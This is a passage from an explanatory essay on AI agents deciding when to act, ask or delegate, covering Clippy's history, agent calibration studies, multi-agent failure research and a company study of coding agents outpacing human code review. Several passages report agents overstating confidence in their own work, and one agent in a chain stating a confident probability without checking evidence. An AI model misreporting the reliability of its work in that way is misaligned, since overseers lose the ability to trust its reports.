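Finally, an agent should consider how disruptive an interruption would be and time its offers of help accordingly. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before calling LookOut themselves. The time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with long messages than with short ones. The paper gives no figures for how often LookOut's decisions suited its users, so the case for these principles rests more on argument than on testing.

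### Lumière, the prototype behind Clippy

Horvitz's group had begun working on interruptions in 1993, with a project on help for users of Microsoft's Excel spreadsheet. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes experiments in which people worked on spreadsheet tasks while an "experimental help system" gave them advice. The advice actually came from human experts in another room, who could see the user's screen but did not know the task.

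The experts could often work out what a user wanted, but they were usually uncertain, and their bad advice was harmful. Users took it seriously even though they knew the system was experimental. When some users tried the features it mentioned, the experts thought they had guessed correctly and sent more advice based on the same wrong guess. With practice, the experts became more cautious and began to write "if you are trying to do x, then...". An agent that learns from its user's reactions could make the same mistake, because someone who follows a suggestion may have been distracted by it rather than helped.

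The Lumière prototype estimated which of about 40 problems an Excel user might have. It used a Bayesian network, a model that connects possible causes to observable signs by probabilities. The signs included wandering through several menus, pausing suddenly and undoing a recent action. The prototype also estimated how likely the user was to welcome help at that moment, and opened a small window if that likelihood exceeded a threshold the user had set. The window had a slider to change how often Lumière offered help, and it closed with a short apology if the user ignored it. Lumière did not offer help again until the problem it rated most likely had changed.

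The Office Assistant shipped in January 1997 without much of this, although it covered thousands of possible goals in each program, far more than the prototype. Horvitz and colleagues report that it kept no lasting profile of the user, did not estimate the user's skill, and did not use the estimate of whether the user would welcome help. It considered only a few recent actions, and ignored them when interpreting a typed question. The Bayesian model produced suggestions only when the user asked for them.

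Horvitz explains on his project page, *Lumiere Project*, that the Office team used a different mechanism, a fairly simple set of rules, to decide when Clippy would appear unasked with tips. The researchers had worried that this would distract people, and hoped that later versions would use their method instead, with windows that users did not have to dismiss.

### Why people disliked Clippy

Clippy's best-known rule was to offer help with a letter whenever someone typed "Dear" and a name at the start of a document. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, calls this "really the mistake" in *042. Clippy*, part of his memoir *Hardcore Software*. Word already showed a tip about its letter-writing feature, and accepting Clippy's offer opened a complicated form whose options most people did not use.

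Clippy repeated its offer to help with a letter no matter how often the user refused, and it never learned the user's name or preferences. Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher whom Microsoft asked in 1998 to help improve the character, recalls both problems in *How I Made Clippy Lovable*. According to *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, an article from SIGCIS, a society of computing historians, the Microsoft engineer Chris Pratley described the Assistant as optimised for first-time use. If the first offer saves a new user five minutes and each later one wastes three seconds, the time saved is gone after a hundred more letters.

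This may also explain why the Assistant did well in testing. Sinofsky remembers extensive trials in several countries, which drew more praise than people would now believe. Short trials mostly capture first encounters, when an offer of help is new and has not yet interrupted anyone repeatedly. Expert users reacted badly from the start, and many wanted to switch it off at once.

Swartz's Stanford thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, found that an agent's label, appearance and manners also affected how people responded to it. Nass tested a version of Clippy that asked whether its advice had helped and, if the user said no, became angry and drafted a complaint to Microsoft. He reports that all 25 people who saw it loved it. The advice was no better than before, which is a reason for caution about likeable agents, since people may trust them more than their judgement deserves.

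Some of the popular history is wrong about how Clippy worked and how users felt about it. SAS's *What can we learn from Clippy about AI?* (2019) states that Bayesian algorithms triggered the pop-ups by estimating whether the user wanted help, but the 1998 paper says the product lacked that feature. *clippy and user experience* (2004) quotes Pratley's view that about half of users liked Clippy, which was not enough because many of the others strongly disliked it.

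The people involved still disagree about the underlying cause. Sinofsky thinks the Bayesian approach was inadequate at the time because Office had too many commands for it to guess well. He also resented a Microsoft researcher's remark to *The Economist* that the product had used too little of the technology. The 1998 account is more specific and was written closer to the events, and it shows that the shipped Assistant did not test the full method. But the full method was never tested with the public either, and forty problems in one program were far easier to tell apart than thousands. Microsoft (2001) announced that Clippy would be off by default in Office XP, saying the software was now so easy to use that Clippy was unnecessary.

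### What the rule needs to know

Horvitz's formula works only if someone can supply the utilities, which differ between people, as Schiaffino and Amandi's survey showed. For the calendar, raising the estimated loss from 0.3 to 0.6 raises *p** from one third to one half, so a poor estimate leads to some needless or missed offers. For the deleted file, nobody can say whether the loss is 51 or 500 without knowing what the file contained.

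The formula also needs calibrated probabilities, so when the agent reports 80%, it must be correct about 80% of the time. This is hard to check for the actions where mistakes do the most harm. An agent that gets three in every hundred deletions wrong is well short of the 0.99 threshold, but it still has about a 5% chance of making a hundred correct deletions in a row.

Language-model agents have been poorly calibrated. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult programming tasks to agents built on three leading models of the time. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

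| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

With a threshold of one third, the estimate for Gemini would justify accepting a typical solution, even though its real success rate was too low. Seeing a finished solution sometimes increased the error. In one task, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before any work began, because the solution depended on a name it could not look up. A reviewer that saw the plausible-looking code raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

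Telling the reviewer to look for bugs cut the share of failed solutions given an estimate of at least 70% from 72% to 45%. For GPT, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, and Kaddour and colleagues got much better calibration by adjusting the original estimates afterwards to match the known results.

Calibration alone would not make the estimates reliable enough for a user to decide which solutions to accept. Given one correct and one failed solution, the ordinary GPT reviewer rated the correct one higher only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After adjustment, its estimates would be accurate on average, but most would lie near the overall success rate of 35%.

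Training can improve the estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding a fairly small model for stating confidence that matched the outcome of its task. In two text-based simulations, the agent became better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, and its success rate did not fall. It did not become reliably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent could pass hard tasks to a person at the start, but its confidence would be little help in judging whether a particular result was sound.

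### When a language-model agent should ask

LookOut estimated what the user wanted, while the coding agents estimated whether their work was correct. An agent that reports one confidence score does not separate these two kinds of uncertainty. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of an agent asked to find a shirt. If the shop has many similar shirts, the agent should choose carefully, but if the user has not given a size, it should ask.

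Matsnev had agents report the two kinds of doubt separately and ask a question when doubt about the request passed a threshold. On simulated household tasks, half of them with details deliberately missing, this raised a combined score for asking when necessary and not asking otherwise by an average of 73% across five models, compared with agents that reported a single confidence score. Real requests may not be incomplete half the time, so the threshold might need resetting. The threshold also doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake would do, so the agent would be as ready to ask about the colour of a shirt as about the recipient of a bank transfer.

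Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, again take the burden of asking into account, with a method that closely resembles Horvitz's. Their agent lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. For each question it could ask, it simulates the user's answers, updates the weights and estimates how good its best action would then be. It subtracts a penalty for the effort of reading and answering the question, and asks only if the result is better than acting at once. For example, if the kitchen has only oat milk, asking whether someone prefers oat or almond is no use, even though the agent doesn't know which they prefer.

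In simulated cooking tasks, this agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's unstated preferences. An agent trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An agent that always asked scored about six points lower than this agent, but the version that beat it had also seen examples of other people's preferences. Without those examples, this agent roughly equalled the one that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions.

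The method also asked less when the user could easily correct the result, which an agent with a fixed threshold would not do. Ordinary reasoning models did not weigh these factors on their own. In a test on ambiguous questions, they rarely asked for clarification when set to reason at length, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that the models used the extra reasoning to compose an answer instead of considering whether to ask. All the users in these experiments were simulated. The agent's estimates of value came from language models, so errors of judgement like those in the coding study could distort its decisions too.

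LookOut could safely wait while the user finished reading. In a long task, waiting does more harm because the agent keeps building on its assumptions. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in the agent's work. On one set of tasks, when the goal was unclear, the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts 40% of the time without clarification. This rose to 78% when clarification came 10% of the way through the work, but only to 50% when it came 30% of the way through. By 70% of the way through, clarification no longer helped.

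Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, were less urgent because agents could find some of them by exploring. Early clarification raised success from 33% to 46%, and clarification still helped slightly halfway through. At the 90% mark, it reduced success to 25%, below the rate for agents that never received it. The samples were small, but a late answer can plausibly do harm if the agent has to rework a nearly finished task.

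The researchers also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, which is debatable, since every task had something missing. Its timing was a clearer fault, because its first question came, on average, 43% of the way through the work. Claude's came, on average, at the halfway point, when learning the real goal would have done little good.

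## Systems of many agents: the pitfalls listed in 1998 and the failures measured since 2025

The assistants in the earlier cases each worked alone for one user. Engineers have also built systems in which several agents divide a task and exchange messages, often because the data or equipment is in several places. In *Pitfalls of Agent-Oriented Development*, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings (1998) listed 24 ways such projects go wrong, in seven categories ranging from company politics to programming. They based the list on their own decade of building these systems. Their model project was ARCHON, a system of agents for managing industrial power networks.

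They warned readers that it was "not a scientific paper". They ran no experiments and did not count how many projects had made each mistake or how many had made it and still succeeded. Since 2025, other researchers have measured failures in teams of language-model agents, and their data make it possible to check some of the list.

### Reasons not to build an agent system

The first pitfall Wooldridge and Jennings listed was overselling agents. They knew of no evidence that any existing agent system would have been harder to build without agents. Dividing a job among agents does not make its parts easier, because some component still has to do each part. If no program can read an X-ray reliably, having ten unreliable programs cooperate will not solve the problem.

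Some managers had read a forecast that agents would bring in $2.6 billion in revenue by 2000, and they started projects with no goal except to have agents. Such a project has no standard for judging progress, so its failure comes as a surprise.

Wooldridge and Jennings proposed that when a solution with agents and one without them seem likely to be equally good, developers should generally choose the one without, because they will understand it better and find it easier to manage and predict. By this rule, someone who wants newsletters moved to a folder should write a mail filter. The rule doesn't cover cases where agents would do the job somewhat better but less predictably, which is common with language models.

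Projects with a good reason to use agents face several other pitfalls. One is mistaking a prototype for a finished system. It is easy to build a few agents that do something fairly useful, but much harder to make them reliable, because they work at the same time, exchange complicated messages and behave differently in different contexts. A prototype usually runs on one computer, where its builder can watch and control everything. The builder loses that central control once the agents run on separate machines.

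Developers also forgot that they were writing software. They worked on how the agents would cooperate and neglected requirements, design and testing, so their projects failed for the same reasons as other software projects. Others put too much artificial intelligence into each agent, adding experimental planners and theorem provers until the agent was unusable. Wooldridge and Jennings advised starting with as little AI as possible and adding more once the simple version was useful.

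### Forty-five channels for ten agents

The pitfall of having too many agents comes with some arithmetic. If each of ten agents can talk to the nine others, multiplying ten by nine counts every channel twice, so there are 45 channels. For *n* agents:

maximum number of channels = *n*(*n* − 1)/2

Connecting *n* agents takes at least *n* − 1 channels. Ten agents need nine, for example when one is a coordinator and the others talk only to it. Doubling the number of agents to twenty raises the minimum to 19 and the maximum from 45 to 190. A designer who lets all the agents talk to each other therefore has about four times as many possible conversations to understand.

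Wooldridge and Jennings thought that even a small group of agents was hard to predict, and that trying to predict one with many agents, often taken to mean more than ten, was "futile". Often the only way to learn what it would do was to run it repeatedly. They also warned against making everything an agent. In one style of programming, calculating the factorial of a number (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 for 5) created that many agents, and managing them took more work than the multiplication.

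Their remedies were to open few communication channels between agents and to keep exchanges simple, such as one request followed by one reply. They also recommended giving the agents some structure, such as a close-knit team, a hierarchy, or an intermediary that communicates on behalf of a group, because many designers had assumed that a set of equal agents could be left to cooperate without any. They considered putting one agent in charge of all the others often impossible and usually undesirable.

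A year later, Wooldridge and Jennings (1999) described in *Software Engineering with Agents* how they had applied this advice in ADEPT. The system reused ARCHON's architecture to prepare British Telecom's quotes for installing customers' networks. Each department had its own agent, as did each person in it. Outsiders dealt with a group's representative instead of its members. Agents negotiated in bulk, so one contract might cover 50 customer checks.

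Representatives reduce the number of channels between agents. Thirty agents who can all talk to each other have 435 possible channels. If they form three groups of ten and only one representative from each group talks to the other groups, there are 45 channels inside each group and three between the groups, or 138 in all.

ADEPT's developers spent a significant part of their effort on tools for tracking what the agents were doing. Wooldridge and Jennings admitted that the project needed stronger testing, especially to show what the agents added. Without that evidence, nobody could say whether ADEPT met their own rule about preferring a solution without agents.

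### What goes wrong in teams of language models

A modern team of agents usually consists of several copies of a language model with different instructions. In ChatDev, for example, the agents play the staff of a software company and take a program through design, coding and testing. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven such systems. Six of them, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, completed between 13% and 59% of their tasks. The tests differed between systems, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

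Six experts read more than 200 records of the agents' work, averaging over 15,000 lines each, to find out why the agents failed. They started without fixed categories and named the faults as they found them. When three of them first labelled the same five records independently, their agreement was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then split, merged and redefined the categories until their agreement reached 0.88. The final list has 14 kinds of failure in three groups.

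| Group | Share of failures | Most frequent kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.8% | Repeating steps (17.1%), departing from the task description (11.0%), not recognising when to stop (9.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Acting against their own reasoning (14.0%), not asking for clarification (11.7%), drifting off the task (7.2%) |
| Checking the work | 21.3% | Stopping too early (7.8%), checking too little (6.8%), checking wrongly (6.7%) |

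Despite its name, the middle group, which makes up more than a third of the failures, includes kinds that don't require a team. An agent working alone can also drift off its task or contradict its own reasoning. Only two of the 14 kinds clearly require a second agent: withholding information from it and ignoring what it says. Together they make up less than 2% of the failures. Counting failures within teams cannot show how many of them a single agent would have avoided, so finding that out requires comparing teams with single agents directly.

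Cemri and colleagues attribute the failures more to how the agents are organised than to how intelligent the models are. They argue that capable people can fail badly in a poorly structured group, and they expect that better models alone will not fix these systems. Their trials give this some support. Clearer roles and a changed structure brought improvements, including one of 15.6% for ChatDev, but did not make the systems reliable. The trials used models that are now old, so they do not show how much a stronger model would have helped.

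Diagnosing failures at scale is difficult too. Cemri and colleagues had a language model label further records, and its labels agreed fairly well with the experts' (kappa = 0.77). But *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that different models gave different detailed causes for a failure even when given the same answers and definitions. Failed runs also often finished without an error message, so a developer who watches only for error messages will count them as successes.

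### Which tasks gain from more agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made the direct comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, first as single agents and then in four kinds of team:

- Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers together without comparing them.
- Decentralised agents debated with each other until they agreed.
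- Centralised agents worked for a coordinator that divided the task and checked their results.
- Hybrid teams had a coordinator, but the agents could also message each other directly.

Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions and a matching computation budget, so a team could not do better just by doing more work. The table shows a single agent's success rate and the relative change in that rate with the best and worst kinds of team.

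| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%, but there were very large gains and very large losses. The records of the agents' work suggest why. Agents can answer the parts of a question about a merger in any order. One can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third studies the effect on operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings.

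Making a stone wall in Minecraft, by contrast, took a single agent three steps. It looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took an instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the team used part of its budget on messages about the other two tasks.

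Kim and colleagues also argue that once a single agent completes more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding agents tends to make the results worse, because there is less room for improvement and coordination still uses up the budget. Their own results fit this threshold loosely. Debating agents improved results on the office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and a coordinator reduced success on the command-line tasks, where the single agent was well below the threshold. The effect behind the figure was also not statistically significant after they corrected for having tested 19 factors. The threshold is a good reason to measure one agent before adding more, but 45% should not be treated as a fixed limit.

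### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues also estimated from the records how much extra work the agents' errors caused, compared with a single agent. The estimate was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debating agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. Independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63% of tasks against 53%), so the 17.2 does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

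Single agents left out something they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases. With a coordinator this fell to about 8%, but independent agents did no better than single agents. Hybrid teams, which had a coordinator and more channels, misunderstood messages or got in each other's way in 12% of cases, against 2% for centralised teams. These results support the 1998 advice to open few channels but count against the reluctance to use a central coordinator.

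That reluctance made more sense for the systems of the time. ARCHON's agents dealt with separate equipment, and ADEPT's represented departments with their own staff and responsibilities, so the work was already divided before anyone designed an agent. In a team of language models, the designer usually chooses to divide the work, and a coordinator can access all of it.

Having other agents check the work can also go wrong in ways that the 1998 list does not mention. The 2026 paper *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes agents that estimated probabilities together.

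In one case, an agent at the end of a chain stated a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence. In another, the agents criticised each other's estimates until the agent that had been right adopted the majority's estimate. Both are single cases, but they show that agreement among similar models is weak evidence that they are correct.

### What coordination uses up

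Larger teams probably spend more of their effort communicating, because the number of channels between agents grows faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues counted turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, and found that a single agent averaged 7.2 per task, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. The curve they fitted to these results predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, 22 times as many as for one. That prediction goes well beyond their main experiments, in which teams had at most four agents.

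Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of up to 32 agents on building web applications. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book on why adding people to a software project can slow it down, which Wooldridge and Jennings also used as their starting point. Wu and colleagues counted tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write and that customers usually pay for. They found that teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent, and they call this size the optimum.

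This optimum is odd for a customer, who pays for the whole team. Total use rose with every increase in the number of agents, so one agent was always cheapest. The measure also leaves out the quality of the application. Wu and colleagues then tested the surgical-team structure that Brooks had recommended, in which specialists work through a coordinator. It performed about as well as existing systems for a similar number of tokens, but took longer.

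### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team of agents that was worth its cost. A lead agent plans the research and creates subagents, which search different sources at the same time and report back. On Anthropic's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

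The early versions made mistakes like those Wooldridge and Jennings listed in 1998. The lead agent created 50 subagents for simple questions, and the agents distracted each other with constant updates. When the lead agent told its subagents only to "research the semiconductor shortage", one investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 and two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Short instructions caused the same problem between agents as they do when a person delegates to an agent.

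Anthropic changed the lead agent's instructions so that each subagent received an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. It also told the lead agent to use one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, perhaps two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

The other remedies were mostly ordinary engineering. The developers saved the agents' progress regularly so that work could resume after a failure without starting again, and they logged the agents' actions to find out why a search had missed something obvious. Even so, small changes to the lead agent could alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably. Anthropic concluded that the gap between a prototype and a working product is often wider than developers expect, a pitfall also listed in 1998.

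The improvement came with a large increase in token use. In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. If a single agent answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, a 90% improvement would bring the team to 76. If a chat uses one unit of tokens, the team uses 1,100 more units than the single agent over the 100 questions, or about 31 for each of the 36 additional correct answers. That is enough to run the single agent nearly eight more times on one question. Using that many extra tokens is reasonable for an investor studying a takeover, but not for someone choosing a restaurant.

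### Teamwork or simply more computation

Anthropic's result does not show how much of the gain came from cooperation. On a public test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in its agents' performance, and Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem.

Researchers have since compared teams and single agents with equal budgets. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested three families of models and five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. Given the same number of thinking tokens, a single agent did as well as the teams or better. *PACE* (2026) reviews similar comparisons, including one with 23 models in which debate between agents often did no better than a majority vote among separate answers when both had the same budget.

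Single agents lost their advantage in the multi-hop study when they could no longer make good use of a long text, and this exception helps to explain Anthropic's success. A search through dozens of companies can produce more material than one context window will hold. Subagents read it in separate windows and pass on only their findings. Running subagents and tool calls in parallel also cut Anthropic's time for complex questions by up to 90%, and a single agent with a larger budget would not have matched that.

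Using several agents instead of one may help less with newer models. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (November 2026) compared the two arrangements in a field close to ARCHON's, using GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In the base-year tests with GPT-6.1 Sol, both produced acceptable plans for all eight power systems. The plans cost the same for five systems, and the team's plans cost slightly more for New York, Mexico and South Africa. The single agent would be preferable here under the 1998 rule, if that rule is extended to the choice between one agent and several.

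### Which of the old pitfalls remain

Some of the 1998 list is out of date. Almost every project that Wooldridge and Jennings knew had spent much of its budget on basic software for passing messages and tracking agents. Developers can now start from an existing framework, and several of the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied were free to use. The warning against too much artificial intelligence also applies much less, because a language model does work that once required several fragile experimental components. The warning against overselling agents is partly outdated too, since they can now do some jobs that no ordinary program could.

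Wooldridge himself thinks that other old mistakes have returned. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a position paper he co-wrote (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025), argues that many current systems use the vocabulary of multi-agent research without its principles. Their agents often follow a script instead of negotiating, and they usually work one at a time, which was already on the 1998 list as a sign of poor design.

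Taking turns does give up the main practical advantage of having several agents. The complaint about scripts is less convincing as advice to designers, because Wooldridge and Jennings had themselves recommended simple requests and replies over richer forms of cooperation, and agents did best on the financial tasks when a coordinator assigned the work.

Two problems are new. In ADEPT, people decided how many agents there would be, but Anthropic's lead agent decides this while it works, so a misjudgement can create 50 agents at once. Agents also now instruct each other in ordinary language, which lets them take on tasks nobody planned for, but their instructions leave the same gaps as a person's.

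### Choosing between a program, one agent and several

If someone can write down the steps in advance, an ordinary program is the best choice, because it does the same thing every time and its owner can read the rules. One agent is worth considering when the right steps depend on what it finds along the way. A team of agents needs a further justification, such as a task that divides into independent parts, more material than one agent can take into account, or a deadline that one agent would miss. A single agent is also cheaper to test than a team, so developers can measure how well it does before they add more agents.

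It also matters whether the agents only read or also change things. Anthropic's subagents search and report, so when two of them duplicate a search, they mainly waste tokens. Agents that edit the same program depend on each other's changes, and one may build on a version that another has just replaced. Anthropic cited these dependencies as one reason its teams of agents were less suited to most coding tasks than to research.

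## Coding agents in a company: what delegation gains and who reviews the work

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can examine before someone merges it. The engineers reached the target in the tenth month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026. It provides some of the strongest evidence that delegating work to agents is worthwhile, and it also tracks what happened to the people who had to check that work.

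### What the company gained

The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI may not have caused all of this increase. To estimate its share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used an AI coding tool, relative to colleagues in the same month. Developers started at different times, so in most months some had not yet used one. They estimated that using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026. Better models or automated reviewers may have caused some of it, but the data can't show how much.

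Even the 1.46 is uncertain, because the company did not choose at random who would use AI. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18% for starting to use AI, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started, and most of the gain came later.

The gain was also uneven. The heaviest users produced about three times as much as before and the lightest users gained nothing, though this may be because productive developers use AI more. Output rose by 44% in codebases begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Spending on Claude Code, one of the company's two main AI tools, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The company did not cap this spending, and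 He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case.

### Whether the extra output was real

The developers, who had a target of doubling their pull requests, do not seem to have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Output barely changed when the target was announced, which is when people gaming it would probably have started. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

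These checks make padding unlikely, but they do not measure what the added code accomplished. Agents may write longer code to do the same job, and some of the extra fixes may have repaired faults that agents introduced.

Quality is harder to judge. When a merged change causes trouble, developers can revert it by undoing it with another pull request. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the period, and a developer's share did not rise after they started using AI. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

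This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the code was sound, because developers revert a change only if someone notices the fault and undoing the change is easier than fixing it. Code that works today but will be hard to modify in two years doesn't get reverted. He and colleagues had no records of incidents or of how maintainable the code was.

### Who reviewed the code

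The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Automated reviewers covered much of the gap.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the number without human review grew more than these percentages show. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. People also commented on more pull requests, about 65 of the 310 compared with 39 of the original 100. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

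Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received written comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish. This threshold rose to 114 hours and then settled at around 73. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, mainly because a smaller share of them received written comments.

Reviewers do not seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month and found that those written with AI were as likely to get a human review as the others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result for public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Pull requests with traces of AI got less human review overall, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for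 it. Humans reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from people who ran fleets of agents, compared with about 80% of those without signs of AI. But humans had reviewed only about 50% of these people's pull requests in early 2024, before they had such tools, so agents explain only part of the difference.

### From written code to released software

He and colleagues had no release records, so they could not see whether the extra pull requests became products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) did measure releases in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Commits, the sets of changes that programmers save as they work, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive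 agents, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. But MIT Sloan reports that developers using these tools started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases.

Review may explain some of the loss, but it can't account for all of it. LeadDev gives another set of figures from the study, in which lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. The largest drop, between lines of code and pull requests, comes before review. Some of the code may be experiments that developers threw away, and some may be longer than it needed to be. The 65% is in line with the gain at He and colleagues' company, so the two studies roughly agree up to the point where review begins. After that, people still have to check each change, make it work with everyone else's and decide when the product is ready.

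Demirer and colleagues express the dependence on people as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and at zero they would be useful only in fixed proportions. In economists' standard formula for two inputs, an elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of 1 − 1/0.25, or −3. If both inputs have equal weight, then

output = (½ × *A*^−3 + ½ × *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

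where *A* is AI effort, *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling *A* alone raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and no further amount of AI adds anything noticeable. Doubling human effort as well doubles output. The equal weights are only for illustration, but with any weights an elasticity this low puts a ceiling on what AI can add while human effort stays the same.

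Releases are an imperfect measure too, since a team that publishes every month may put more into each release. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps and no increase in total use. That makes it harder to believe that the gain was much larger than the release counts suggest. It doesn't prove the new apps were worthless, since people have limited time to use apps.

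### Similar tasks with very different success rates

A company could direct its reviewers to the riskiest work if it knew where agents fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish tasks without human intervention for the company's own researchers, who delegate a lot of work to them. In October 2026, agents did so for 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

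If a task twice as long were like two of the shorter tasks in a row, with independent chances of failure, agents would finish only about 21% of the longer ones (0.46 × 0.46). They finished more than that, perhaps because they repair some of their errors, or because researchers choose carefully which long tasks to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks had changed, so better delegation could also explain some of the improvement over time.

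The kind of task mattered more than its length. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching a model's training for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. Both are technical jobs that a manager could easily assign to the same engineer. After a month of good results from delegating the monitoring, a manager would have little reason to expect agents to fail at the other job three times in four.

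One possible explanation is that agents do better when success is easy to verify. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws that distinction after a test in which agents received the research questions of two unpublished papers and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. But this explanation does not obviously account for OpenAI's gap, because engineers can measure whether a model's serving code is fast and gives the right output. A description of a task is a poor guide to how well agents will do it, so a team needs a record of results for each kind of task.

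### When delegation pays

Suppose a task takes a developer four hours by hand. Explaining it to an agent takes one hour, so the agent saves three. Checking the result takes one hour. In a fraction *q* of cases the result is so bad that the developer discards it and does the task by hand, which takes four hours. The average saving is

3 − 1 − 4*q* = 2 − 4*q* hours

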